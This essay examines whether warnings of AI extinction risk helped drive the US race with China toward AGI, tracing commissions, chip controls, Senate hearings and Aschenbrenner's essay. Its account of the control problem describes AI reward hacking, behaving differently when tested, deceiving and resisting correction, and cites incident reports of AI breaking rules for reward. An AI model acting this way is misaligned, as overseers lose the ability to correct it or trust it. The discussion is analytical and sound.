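# Catastrophic-risk warnings and the national security race to AGI

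## How a warning can become a reason to race

Supporters of a national security race to AGI argue that the United States must build artificial general intelligence before China does, because the first country to have it would gain a lead that the other could not close. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan government panel that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

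For a year and a half before that, some of the people who build and study AI had been warning that it might end the human species. In May 2023, researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, printed in full in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories wanted caution, and the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the statement, cited the avoidance of nuclear war in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* as proof that countries can cooperate against a danger of this size.

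Warnings like this one may have taught officials how valuable AI would be. Or officials may have already decided to beat China at every advanced technology, and would have adopted the same policy without any warnings. To tell which explanation is right, one has to trace each part of the argument for racing to its source.

### Three terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The exact threshold varies by source, which matters in a race because it determines what counts as winning. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. OpenAI's public definition requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) mentions leaked documents in which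 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) analyses a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. It leaves AGI aside because a country might profit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case the second country to build it could do as well as the first.

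A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The term comes from *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines that outthink people, where it means technological and other superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". The EA Forum's wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the superiority required depends on the state of the world (what would have conquered the world in the year 1000 would not do so now) and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. The holder can be any agent, including a government, a company or the AI itself, and much of the disagreement about racing comes from writers having different holders in mind.

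### The power claim and the control claim

A typical warning of catastrophe says that advanced AI will bring enormous power (the power claim) and that its builders may be unable to control it (the control claim). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* covers the first in chapter 5, "Decisive Strategic Advantage", and the second in chapter 9, "The Control Problem".

The argument for the power claim starts from the premise that AI as able as the best human workers could do most work. Large groups of such systems, working together, would speed up science and the economy, and a country with far better technology and far more wealth would soon have a far stronger military. If AI systems also speed up the research that produces the next AI systems, capability may rise from human level to far beyond it in a short time, a process known as an intelligence explosion.

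Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give a recent version of the control claim. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, but a reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. Training also rewards good behaviour whatever the goal behind it, so systems with many different goals can behave equally well in training and could then behave very differently afterwards. Current systems can also often tell when someone is testing them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, and it could do great harm to people as a by-product, without any hostility.

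Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood of this is still disputed. They cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also point to incident reports from August 2026 as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. These include OpenAI's own report on the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

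A warning about losing control of AI depends on the claim that AI will be powerful, because losing control of a weak system would only be a nuisance. Anyone giving the warning therefore has to convince the audience of AI's power first, and the audience may accept that claim and ignore the warning about control.

The destructive power described in a warning, though, is not necessarily power that a racing government can use. The 2023 sentence compares AI with pandemics as well as with nuclear war. A state that gets the bomb first can use it against its enemies, but a state gains no such advantage by being the first to get a pandemic. A technology could be capable of killing nearly everyone and still be useless to its owner. Aguirre, who makes both claims in a strong form, thinks AGI is like this: it will "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". So a listener who goes from "this could kill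 us all" to "we need it first" has assumed that the owner will be in charge.

### The argument for racing

Written out as premises, the case for a national race is this:

1. The first holder of AGI gains a lasting advantage.
2. A rival will build it.
3. It would be worse for the rival to hold it.
4. The control problem is solvable, or is the lesser danger.

Therefore the country should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a similar reconstruction of the case, also with four assumptions. They make it a separate assumption that AGI is feasible soon, which premises 1 and 2 here take for granted. They treat control as an objection that many racers acknowledge and then answer.

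Premise 1 takes the claim that superintelligence would be extremely powerful and adds that this power would belong to whoever controls it. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, states the premise most clearly. He writes that American leadership in hypersonic missiles or stealth aircraft is highly desirable but "not strictly necessary", because a country that falls behind in one weapon can make up for it with others. He thinks nothing could make up for falling behind in superintelligence. If he is right, the United States cannot accept second place.

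Premise 1 is demanding, and Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions it requires. The jump in military capability must be extremely fast, because if progress were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up. The new capability must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because otherwise the loser could still threaten to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts the second condition and argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Others think spies would soon wipe out any lead. Still, an official can act on premise 1 even if it is false.

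Premises 2 and 3 come from rivalry with China. They would read just as well with "quantum computing" in place of "AGI", and someone who had never heard of extinction risk could hold both. Aschenbrenner writes of what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI, and says that Americans should act on the assumption of an all-out Chinese effort, but he does not claim to have found a Chinese AGI programme. He supports premise 3 by arguing that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, with robot police that never mutiny, though he concedes that he does not know the Party's intentions. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also holds premise 3, but it is optimistic about AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its essay on how AI will save the world, which calls Chinese dominance in AI the single greatest risk of the technology.

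Premise 4 contradicts the warnings, or at least the weight they put on control. In one version, held by Aschenbrenner (2024), control of systems much smarter than people is unsolved but "a solvable problem", although failure could easily be catastrophic. In the other, control may fail, but that is a lesser danger than a Chinese victory. Both versions directly contradict the view of someone like Aguirre, who thinks no human institution can reliably control a superintelligence. But the second is compatible with a warning that puts the chance of disaster at a few percent, because a reader could accept that estimate, judge a Chinese victory to be the worse risk, and race anyway.

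Aschenbrenner goes further and uses the control claim to argue for speed. He writes that a country with a two-year lead can use part of that time to make its systems safe, while one with a two-month lead would risk losing it by slowing down at all. On this view, greater worry about control is a reason to want a larger lead. Katzke and Futerman answer that premise 1 makes premise 4 harder to believe. A system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. And loss of control is, in theory, most likely during the very fast growth in capability that premise 1 requires.

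Even if all four premises are true, it follows that a country should race only if racing would leave it better off than restraint would. Risk researchers dispute that as well.

### The missing premise

The causal question is which of these premises officials lacked before anyone warned them.

If they already believed that China would build whatever it could and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, they held premises 2 and 3. A warning could then have completed the argument by supplying premise 1, if they accepted the power claim and disregarded the control claim.

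But officials could have reached some form of premise 1 without the warnings. According to a paper on international security that OpenAI hosts, general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. That is a reason to want the lead in AI that doesn't depend on any risk of extinction. Katzke and Futerman, writing in December 2024, thought the dominant view in American politics was still that the United States should keep a general technological advantage over China, which they distinguished from a race to superintelligence. A general advantage has no finishing line, and as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark, there is no such thing as a GDP race. So the warnings may have contributed the idea of a finishing line rather than the wish to lead.

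Premise 4 is odd because an official might never have needed it. Only people who have absorbed the control claim need an answer to it. Aguirre calls controllability the "unstated assumption" of national racing, and an official who says nothing about control is as likely to have never heard the claim as to have heard and dismissed it.

The rivalry and the warnings may also both have been necessary for officials to choose to race. Nobody can test whether they would have raced given the same rivalry but no warnings, so the evidence has to be indirect.

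### Evidence that can separate the explanations

The order of events can rule out a warning's influence but cannot establish it. The warnings cannot have caused a measure against Chinese AI that predates them. The Commission's proposal came five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, so the essay could have influenced it, but rapid progress in AI could instead have prompted both. It is also hard to say when the warnings began. Bostrom's book had been on sale for ten years by the time of the proposal, and an official might have read it at any point in those years.

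In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China. He expressed premise 1 and the rivalry with China, but said nothing about control. An official's statement cannot show where a belief came from or whether it is the official's real reason. Sometimes officials give hardly any reason at all. Aguirre found "surprisingly little justification" in the Commission's report for its leading recommendation. He also asserts that when certain military and national security leaders privately discuss a catastrophically risky technology, they ask "how do we get this first?" If he is right, the public record is the wrong place to look for their reasons. But he names no leader or meeting, so his assertion is weak evidence.

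**Borrowed wording.** An official paper that promised a "decisive strategic advantage" from "superintelligence" would be using Bostrom's vocabulary, some of which has reached military writing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls for the "Free World" both to win the AGI race and to avert existential risks, and mentions that AI researchers are among those pressing policymakers to take the matter seriously. The phrase "Manhattan Project" is much weaker evidence of borrowing, because two people can both use it without having read each other. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and describes nuclear comparisons as frequent in academic, policy and public discourse. The Manhattan Project comparison is also old. A commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence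 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's fifth chapter, already called the project "our canonical example" of a decisive strategic advantage. Even a rare phrase shows only that its user met the idea somewhere, perhaps after making up their mind.

One way to test whether extinction warnings contributed to the AI race is to compare US policy on AI with US policy on technologies that nobody called an extinction risk. The United States raced the Soviet Union to the Moon without any such warning, and Hatz cites work that puts much of that race down to prestige. If the US government has treated hypersonic missiles or quantum computing much as it treats AI, then rivalry is enough to produce such a policy. If it has treated AI as markedly more important, rivalry alone doesn't explain the difference. But the warnings may not be the explanation, because no other technology differs from AI only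 in lacking them. AI has uses in nearly every industry, and its commercial value could by itself account for special treatment. Equal treatment wouldn't settle the question either, because the warnings might still have contributed to this race even if rivalry alone can start one.

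## US policy on Chinese AI before June 2024

The US rivalry with China over AI predates *Situational Awareness*, which Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Three years earlier, a federal commission had told Congress that the United States must win a competition with China in AI. By the time the essay appeared, the US government had spent twenty months restricting China's access to the chips that train large AI models. It is less clear what officials in those years thought they were competing for, and whether that included AGI.

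### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence bill. It is separate from the US-China commission that proposed the AGI programme in 2024. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the NSCAI. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners, The Washington Times (2021) reported. The commission submitted its final report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

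The *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) argued that only the United States and China had the resources to lead the world in AI, and that China could overtake the United States within a decade. It cited China's 2017 plan to lead the field by 2030 and said that "we must win the AI competition". It called for armed forces ready to use AI widely by 2025, an American lead of at least two generations in chips, and at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research. The Senate AI Working Group, four senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, took up the spending target in 2024.

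The commissioners also held a version of the power claim. NSCAI's *The Final Report* calls AI "a source of enormous power for countries that harness" it, but the commissioners thought this power came from using AI everywhere rather than from any single invention. NSCAI's *Executive Summary* says that AI is unlike a stealth bomber and that the race for AI supremacy is "not like the space race to the moon". The January draft describes putting AI to work as a slog and says many of the most important effects will likely come from algorithms that already exist. In NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commissioners expected world leadership to go to the country with the most resilient and productive economy. Katzke and Futerman distinguish this kind of general technological lead from a race to superintelligence.

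General AI was a small part of this policy discussion. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* placed "more general" AI last among five research frontiers and described the systems of the day as having narrow, deep skills and no common sense. It also said that forecasting was difficult, since few people five years earlier had predicted programs that could write almost like a person.

The control claim appears only in a weaker, related form. The commissioners wrote one chapter on "justified confidence" in AI systems and another on the risks of autonomous weapons, including accidental escalation. They worried that a system might not work as designed and that soldiers would then refuse to use it. This is an ordinary concern about unreliable equipment, quite different from the concern that a system might resist its owner.

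They were also fairly moderate about China. Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that they thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all technology trade.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

The Biden administration soon wanted more than a two-generation lead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He spoke at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Schmidt founded to carry on NSCAI's work.

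Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first set of controls. Companies needed a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The second threshold mattered because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together. BIS also restricted the sale of equipment for making advanced chips, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such chips.

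Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, responded with versions for China that calculated as fast as before but exchanged data more slowly, which put them just inside the rules. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange threshold and judging chips on their total processing power and their processing power per unit of area. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries so that Chinese buyers could not simply order through them.

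The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave military and human rights reasons for its 2022 export controls. It said advanced chips would help China develop weapons, including nuclear ones, make military decisions faster and monitor its own people. BIS gave much the same reasons in 2023, and did not base its case in either year on AGI or the danger of losing control of AI.

The design of the rules reveals little more about motive. Someone who expected AGI to come from very large training runs would want to keep exactly these chips from China, but so would someone who had never thought about AGI and was worried about supercomputers used to simulate nuclear explosions.

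Earlier measures are more informative. The Trump administration barred American firms from supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE for some months in 2018, put its larger rival Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, and added China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, in 2020. Extinction warnings had nothing to do with these decisions. In August 2023, President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese advanced chips and quantum computing as well as AI. Nobody calls quantum computing an extinction risk, so rivalry with China was evidently enough to put a technology on the list. The chip controls were harsher than anything the government did about quantum computing at the time, but that could be because chips also go into nearly every modern weapon.

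### Risk researchers and the chip controls

Some of the people who worked on this policy were concerned about human extinction. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a funder that counts catastrophic risk from AI among its main causes, gave Georgetown University $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who had published "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in 2007. He later served on NSCAI and worked on the White House National Security Council, as he told a Senate committee in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023). He then became president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon.

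CSET's analysts studied where China depended on foreign chip-making equipment and argued for controls at those points. One of them, Saif Khan, later worked on technology at the National Security Council. Researchers funded by a donor concerned about catastrophic risk therefore produced part of the analysis behind the chip controls, and some of them held official posts while the government was developing its policy.

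People disagree about how much difference this made. Some in the AI safety movement have celebrated the export controls as a success of its policy work. Others agree that the movement helped bring them about but regret it, because they think export controls amount to a declaration of hostility and that nobody would support them without already believing in an arms race. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI staff in Congress and federal agencies, and quoted critics who thought the money was steering Washington towards remote dangers.

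There are good reasons to discount the larger claims about CSET's influence. The campaign against Huawei began when CSET was a few months old. Matheny left the White House for RAND in the summer of 2022, before BIS issued the rules. Senior officials such as Sullivan had their own reasons to want a lead over China. CSET probably had more effect on which chips and machines the controls covered than on the decision to impose them.

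CSET's case for controls rested on national security, and an official could accept all of it without hearing about extinction. So even if the risk researchers were indispensable, their influence would not show that the extinction warning persuaded anyone. They may have shaped the policy through their expertise on chips alone.

### A Senate hearing in April 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Four weeks later, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, brought up the letter at a Senate subcommittee hearing on military uses of AI. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he thought the greater risk was "taking a pause while our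 near-peer competitors leap ahead of us", and that AI would be "the determining factor in all future great power competition".

The letter had asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but Rounds told the witnesses only that it cited "a risk to society". No one answered the question about control, and the discussion turned to whether China would also stop. All three witnesses thought a pause was unworkable or unwise. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells software to the military, asked what would be different in five months and 29 days, apart from having given up an advantage.

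Rounds's belief that AI was valuable doesn't seem to have come from the letter. In his opening statement he had already spoken of winning "the race for global AI leadership", and he traced the idea that AI would change the battlefield to a 2018 Pentagon strategy. Senator Joe Manchin, the chairman, went further, saying that others could develop all the hypersonic missiles they liked, but AI "changes the game". Aschenbrenner made a very similar comparison fourteen months later, though Manchin was talking about better information and more accurate weapons, not superintelligence.

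Nobody at the hearing used the words "AGI", "superintelligence" or "extinction". Senator Gary Peters came closest when he said, while discussing job disruption, that he was not "a robot apocalypse guy". Rounds, a pilot, explained AI to people back home as an autopilot that would also decide "where it wants to go", but he didn't sound alarmed.

One of the witnesses, Matheny (2023), warned in his prepared statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, that China wanted to overtake the United States, and he asked for strong chip controls. He also asked the Defense Department to use its legal powers over industry to make companies report very large training runs, suggesting a threshold of 10²⁷ bit operations. He wanted the government to invest in ways to test AI systems for safety before release, and in controls built into chips that would stop anyone from training large models without safeguards.

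Matheny told the senators he supported these measures because he worried that AI would be used to design cyberweapons and bioweapons, probably with models stolen from the United States or built on American chips. Someone worried about losing control of AGI would want the same measures for a different reason. He thought the best argument for a pause was that it would give American labs time to protect their models from theft. He described the chip controls as a first step towards governing AI, because they would at least delay China. He also suggested research into ways of sabotaging other countries' models. His testimony shows how concern about safety and concern about China could lead to the same measures, which senators could then adopt because of China alone.

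At least one proposal became policy, and it partly reflected the concern about losing control of AI. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs under the Defense Production Act, the law Matheny had named. The order's definition of the models it covered included those that might evade human control through deception.

### From the extinction statement to the Senate forums

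The one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI appeared on 30 May 2023, six weeks after the hearing. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Chinese researchers, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern neural networks.

The sentence was short enough for hundreds of people to agree on, and it left out how AI might cause extinction. Readers could imagine machines escaping control or terrorists using an AI-designed virus. The second reading fits easily into national security policy, which usually responds to a dangerous weapon by keeping it from enemies. So even this warning, the best known of all, only implied the control claim.

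That autumn Schumer, Rounds and two other senators held nine closed forums with more than 150 experts. Altman and Bill Gates, who had both signed the extinction statement, attended the first, along with Schmidt and Alex Karp, the head of Palantir. The eighth forum covered long-term risk, and Schumer had advertised it as being about "doomsday scenarios". Bengio took part, as did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about loss of control, and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who considers such fears overblown, also spoke.

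The ninth forum, on national security, was held the same day, 6 December 2023. *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists "maximizing AI development to bolster America's military capabilities" as part of the subject. Schmidt and Karp returned. The other guests included the heads of the weapons maker Anduril, the drone company Shield AI and Scale AI, which prepares training data, as well as a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Civil liberties advocates from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center, both critics of the security agencies, also attended. Bengio, Russell and Bourgon were not on the guest list.

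The senators heard about the risk of losing control of AI in one meeting and about using AI against rivals in another, mostly from different people. Nobody at the second meeting was responsible for asking whether the military could control the AI systems it was being urged to build.

### What the Senate roadmap said about AGI

The four senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024, less than three weeks before *Situational Awareness* appeared. The 31-page document drew on the forums and on a classified briefing for all senators (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). Critics objected to its focus on innovation and its lack of detail (Frazier, 2024, *The Road to Regulating AI*).

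In the introduction to its report, the Senate AI Working Group listed "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" among the possible risks of AI. The senators did not repeat the phrase in the chapter on AI risks, which covers testing, auditing and standards for release. They did not mention AGI in that chapter either, but did in two passages of the chapter on national security.

In the first, they praised the intelligence agencies for monitoring AI "developed by adversaries, including artificial general intelligence (AGI)", and asked for legislation to continue this monitoring. In the second, they acknowledged "the significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" around AGI and the lack of an agreed definition. They asked Senate committees to define AGI better, to "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and then to develop a policy based on the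 answers.

These passages suggest that Congress was not yet committed to an AGI race. Senators who believed that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest would probably not have asked committees to find out how likely AGI was. But they did take the power of AI seriously. They wanted a way to decide when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, and suggested the rules for nuclear weapons secrets as a model. They also asked about using security mechanisms on AI chips as part of export policy, an idea close to one of Matheny's.

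In their roadmap, the senators acknowledged that AGI would pose risks but didn't say that its builders might be unable to control it. *Turning Vision into Action*, the Future of Life Institute's June 2024 reply to the roadmap, organized the subject differently, discussing AGI together with the testing of advanced systems and giving national security a separate chapter.

Within a year, people from the same institutions were speaking about AGI far more confidently. In a January memo, SCSP (2025) described an intense competition with China over AGI and expected "the next level of AGI" that same year. NSCAI's *Staff List* names Ylli Bajraktari, who runs SCSP, as executive director, so the person who managed the 2021 report now led an organisation that treated AGI as central. In March, Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder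 weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). RAND's president, Matheny, had not mentioned AGI by name when he testified to one of the committee's subcommittees two years earlier.

*Situational Awareness* came out between these dates, but AI systems also became much more capable in those two years, and AI companies talked openly about building AGI. SCSP cited a blog post by Altman for its forecast.

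## The Situational Awareness essay and who read it

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay that linked a detailed forecast of AGI to the rivalry with China. Officials in Washington already took the rivalry for granted, but senators had only just asked committees to define AGI. Aschenbrenner argues that AI will match the best human researchers by about 2027, that superintelligence will probably follow within a year or a few years, and that the US government will have to take charge of AI development to keep China from winning.

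### From alignment research to an investment fund

Aschenbrenner came from the circles that had produced the warnings. According to an October 2025 profile in Fortune, he entered Columbia University at 15, graduated at 19 and helped found its chapter of effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement that has paid for much research on AI risk. He then worked at the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, until Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. The next year he joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems far smarter than people.

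OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying that he had leaked internal information. He says that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers, and that the real reason was a memo in which he called the company's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denies that his complaints about security led to his dismissal. Weak security at the labs is one of the essay's main themes, and he writes about it with first-hand experience but also while in dispute with OpenAI over it.

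The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts that Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund alongside the essay. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion and held shares in chip and power companies that would profit from an AI boom. When he announced the essay, he wrote in an investor's terms that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." He gains if people believe his forecasts, but he also seems to believe them, since a spokesperson told Fortune that almost all his wealth was in the fund.

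### From GPT-4 to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner starts with OpenAI's four-year improvement from GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compares to a smart high-school student. He measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power behind leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year (roughly threefold), and better algorithms produced a similar gain by getting more out of the same chips. Together, these gains multiply a model's effective computing power by ten each year, or by ten thousand in four years. He expects further gains from "unhobbling", or turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out long tasks by itself. He concludes that a second jump of the same size by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", and that it would bring AI to the level of an expert.

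This extrapolation doesn't depend on the literature on catastrophic risk, but the next step relies on it heavily. In his second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner asks what happens once AI can do AI research, which is done entirely on computers. Based on the number of chips he expects companies to own by 2027, he estimates that they could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, soon at many times human speed. If these automated researchers made algorithms improve ten times faster, a decade of progress would take one year.

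Aschenbrenner spends much of the chapter on reasons this might not happen. He takes limited computing power most seriously, because 100 million automated researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. His friend James Bradbury points out that universities already have tens of thousands of AI researchers, who contribute little to the leading models because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner answers that many academics work on other problems and don't know what the labs know. He also thinks automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments on bugs and bad ideas.

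Another objection is that new ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner replies with a rough calculation: algorithms became about a hundred times more efficient in four years, while a leading lab's research staff grew perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold gain lets a lab run a hundred times more automated researchers, and the next such gain takes only ten times more researchers, progress can sustain itself. But on his own trendline, computing power also grew about a hundredfold over four years. If the extra chips produced part of the improvement, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve less than he supposes.

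He allows for a slower timetable, in which AI makes research 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027, can do more than 90 percent of it a year later, and reaches superintelligence around 2028 or 2029.

Aschenbrenner openly credits the earlier work he draws on here. He begins the chapter with the 1965 passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", and he cites Tom Davidson, Carl Shulman and the research group Epoch AI for the economics. Shulman, who has long worked on AI forecasting and safety, later became research director of Aschenbrenner's fund.

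### The military lead and how China could close it

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in war. He writes that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, which had the fourth-largest army in the world. The ground war lasted a hundred hours, with 292 coalition dead and at least 20,000 Iraqi dead. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than a decade.

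China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could disarm it. He imagines sensors that can find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remains. Nobody has invented these things, and they would have to work almost perfectly, since a handful of surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's largest cities. Aschenbrenner took Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage and added a date, a specific opponent, and this sketch of how nuclear deterrence might fail.

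Aschenbrenner's case that China could compete depends on chips, electricity and theft. He thought Chinese factories could already make adequate chips, though for the same performance they would cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's. China had also added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, so it could probably power the largest computing centres sooner. It lacked the algorithms. He expected the American lead in these to be equivalent to having ten or even a hundred times as much computing power within a few years, but only if the labs could keep their methods secret.

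In *Lock Down the Labs*, Leopold Aschenbrenner accuses the leading AI labs of handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". Spies who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the finished system. If they learned only the methods, they could still train their own, and he thinks someone could explain the essentials in an hour-long phone call.

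Others who looked at the labs were also worried. Five days after the essay appeared, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, had questioned insiders at several labs and heard of employees taking their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work. A later RAND report treats methods as much harder to contain than weights, because the knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. That supports Aschenbrenner's worry about leaks but makes the one-hour phone call less plausible, although he argues that Chinese engineers already have most of the practical skill they would need.

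The part of the essay about protecting American trade secrets from Chinese spies draws least on the risk literature. It would also have been the easiest for an official to use because, like the chip controls, it requires no belief in superintelligence.

### A government project by 2027 or 2028

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028. He says the government need not nationalise the labs. They could work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge more or less "voluntarily" into a joint venture. Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

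He argues that companies cannot do this alone because only the state could keep out Chinese intelligence, and because competition would push companies to rush through the most dangerous period. He also thinks it would be absurd to give command of the world's most powerful weapon to a chief executive, who might use it to overthrow the government. He wants the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, and close allies to join as Britain joined the atomic bomb project. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

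Aschenbrenner expects warnings about AGI to have little effect on the US government until events confirm them. He recalls that American leaders ignored Covid until the danger was obvious, then shut down the country within weeks. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that an atomic bomb was possible and drafted the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the government responded with a committee and $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's research. It only began a full-scale effort in December 1941. Aschenbrenner thinks something will similarly frighten Washington about AI, perhaps an AI system that hacks critical infrastructure or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs, and that around 2026 or 2027 officials will ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project.

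It is unclear whether the project was Aschenbrenner's own idea. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy report on how to secure such a programme, people in Silicon Valley's AI scene had discussed it for years. Aschenbrenner says most of his friends in San Francisco had never thought of it, though they found it obvious once he brought it up.

### What he says about loss of control

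Aschenbrenner explains the control problem in far more detail than the NSCAI or the Senate working group had. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, he describes how developers have people rate a model's answers, then train it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This stops working once the raters cannot judge the answers. If an AI system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, no human rater could tell whether the code contained a security flaw. An AI trained to make money might learn to lie or seek power because those strategies succeed. He thinks failures could range from a single agent committing fraud to "a robot rebellion".

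Much of the chapter follows the thinking of Aschenbrenner's former team at OpenAI. When OpenAI announced the team, it acknowledged that it had no way to prevent a superintelligence from going rogue, and said it would try to build an automated researcher to work on the problem. Aschenbrenner similarly proposes that people use AI assistants to check the first systems that are somewhat smarter than humans. Once they trusted those systems, they would run millions of copies to work out how to control the next generation. As evidence for this plan, he cites an experiment he took part in at OpenAI, in which a small model supervised a larger one and closed some of the gap between them. In case the training fails, he also wants the most advanced systems kept on isolated computers under constant monitoring.

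He is optimistic enough about this to write that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, war and permanent dictatorship. He opposes a pause, and in *V. Parting Thoughts* he criticises both the "doomers" who want one and the enthusiasts who deny any danger. He calls his own position "AGI realism" and argues that superintelligence is a matter of national security, and that America must lead and take the risks seriously.

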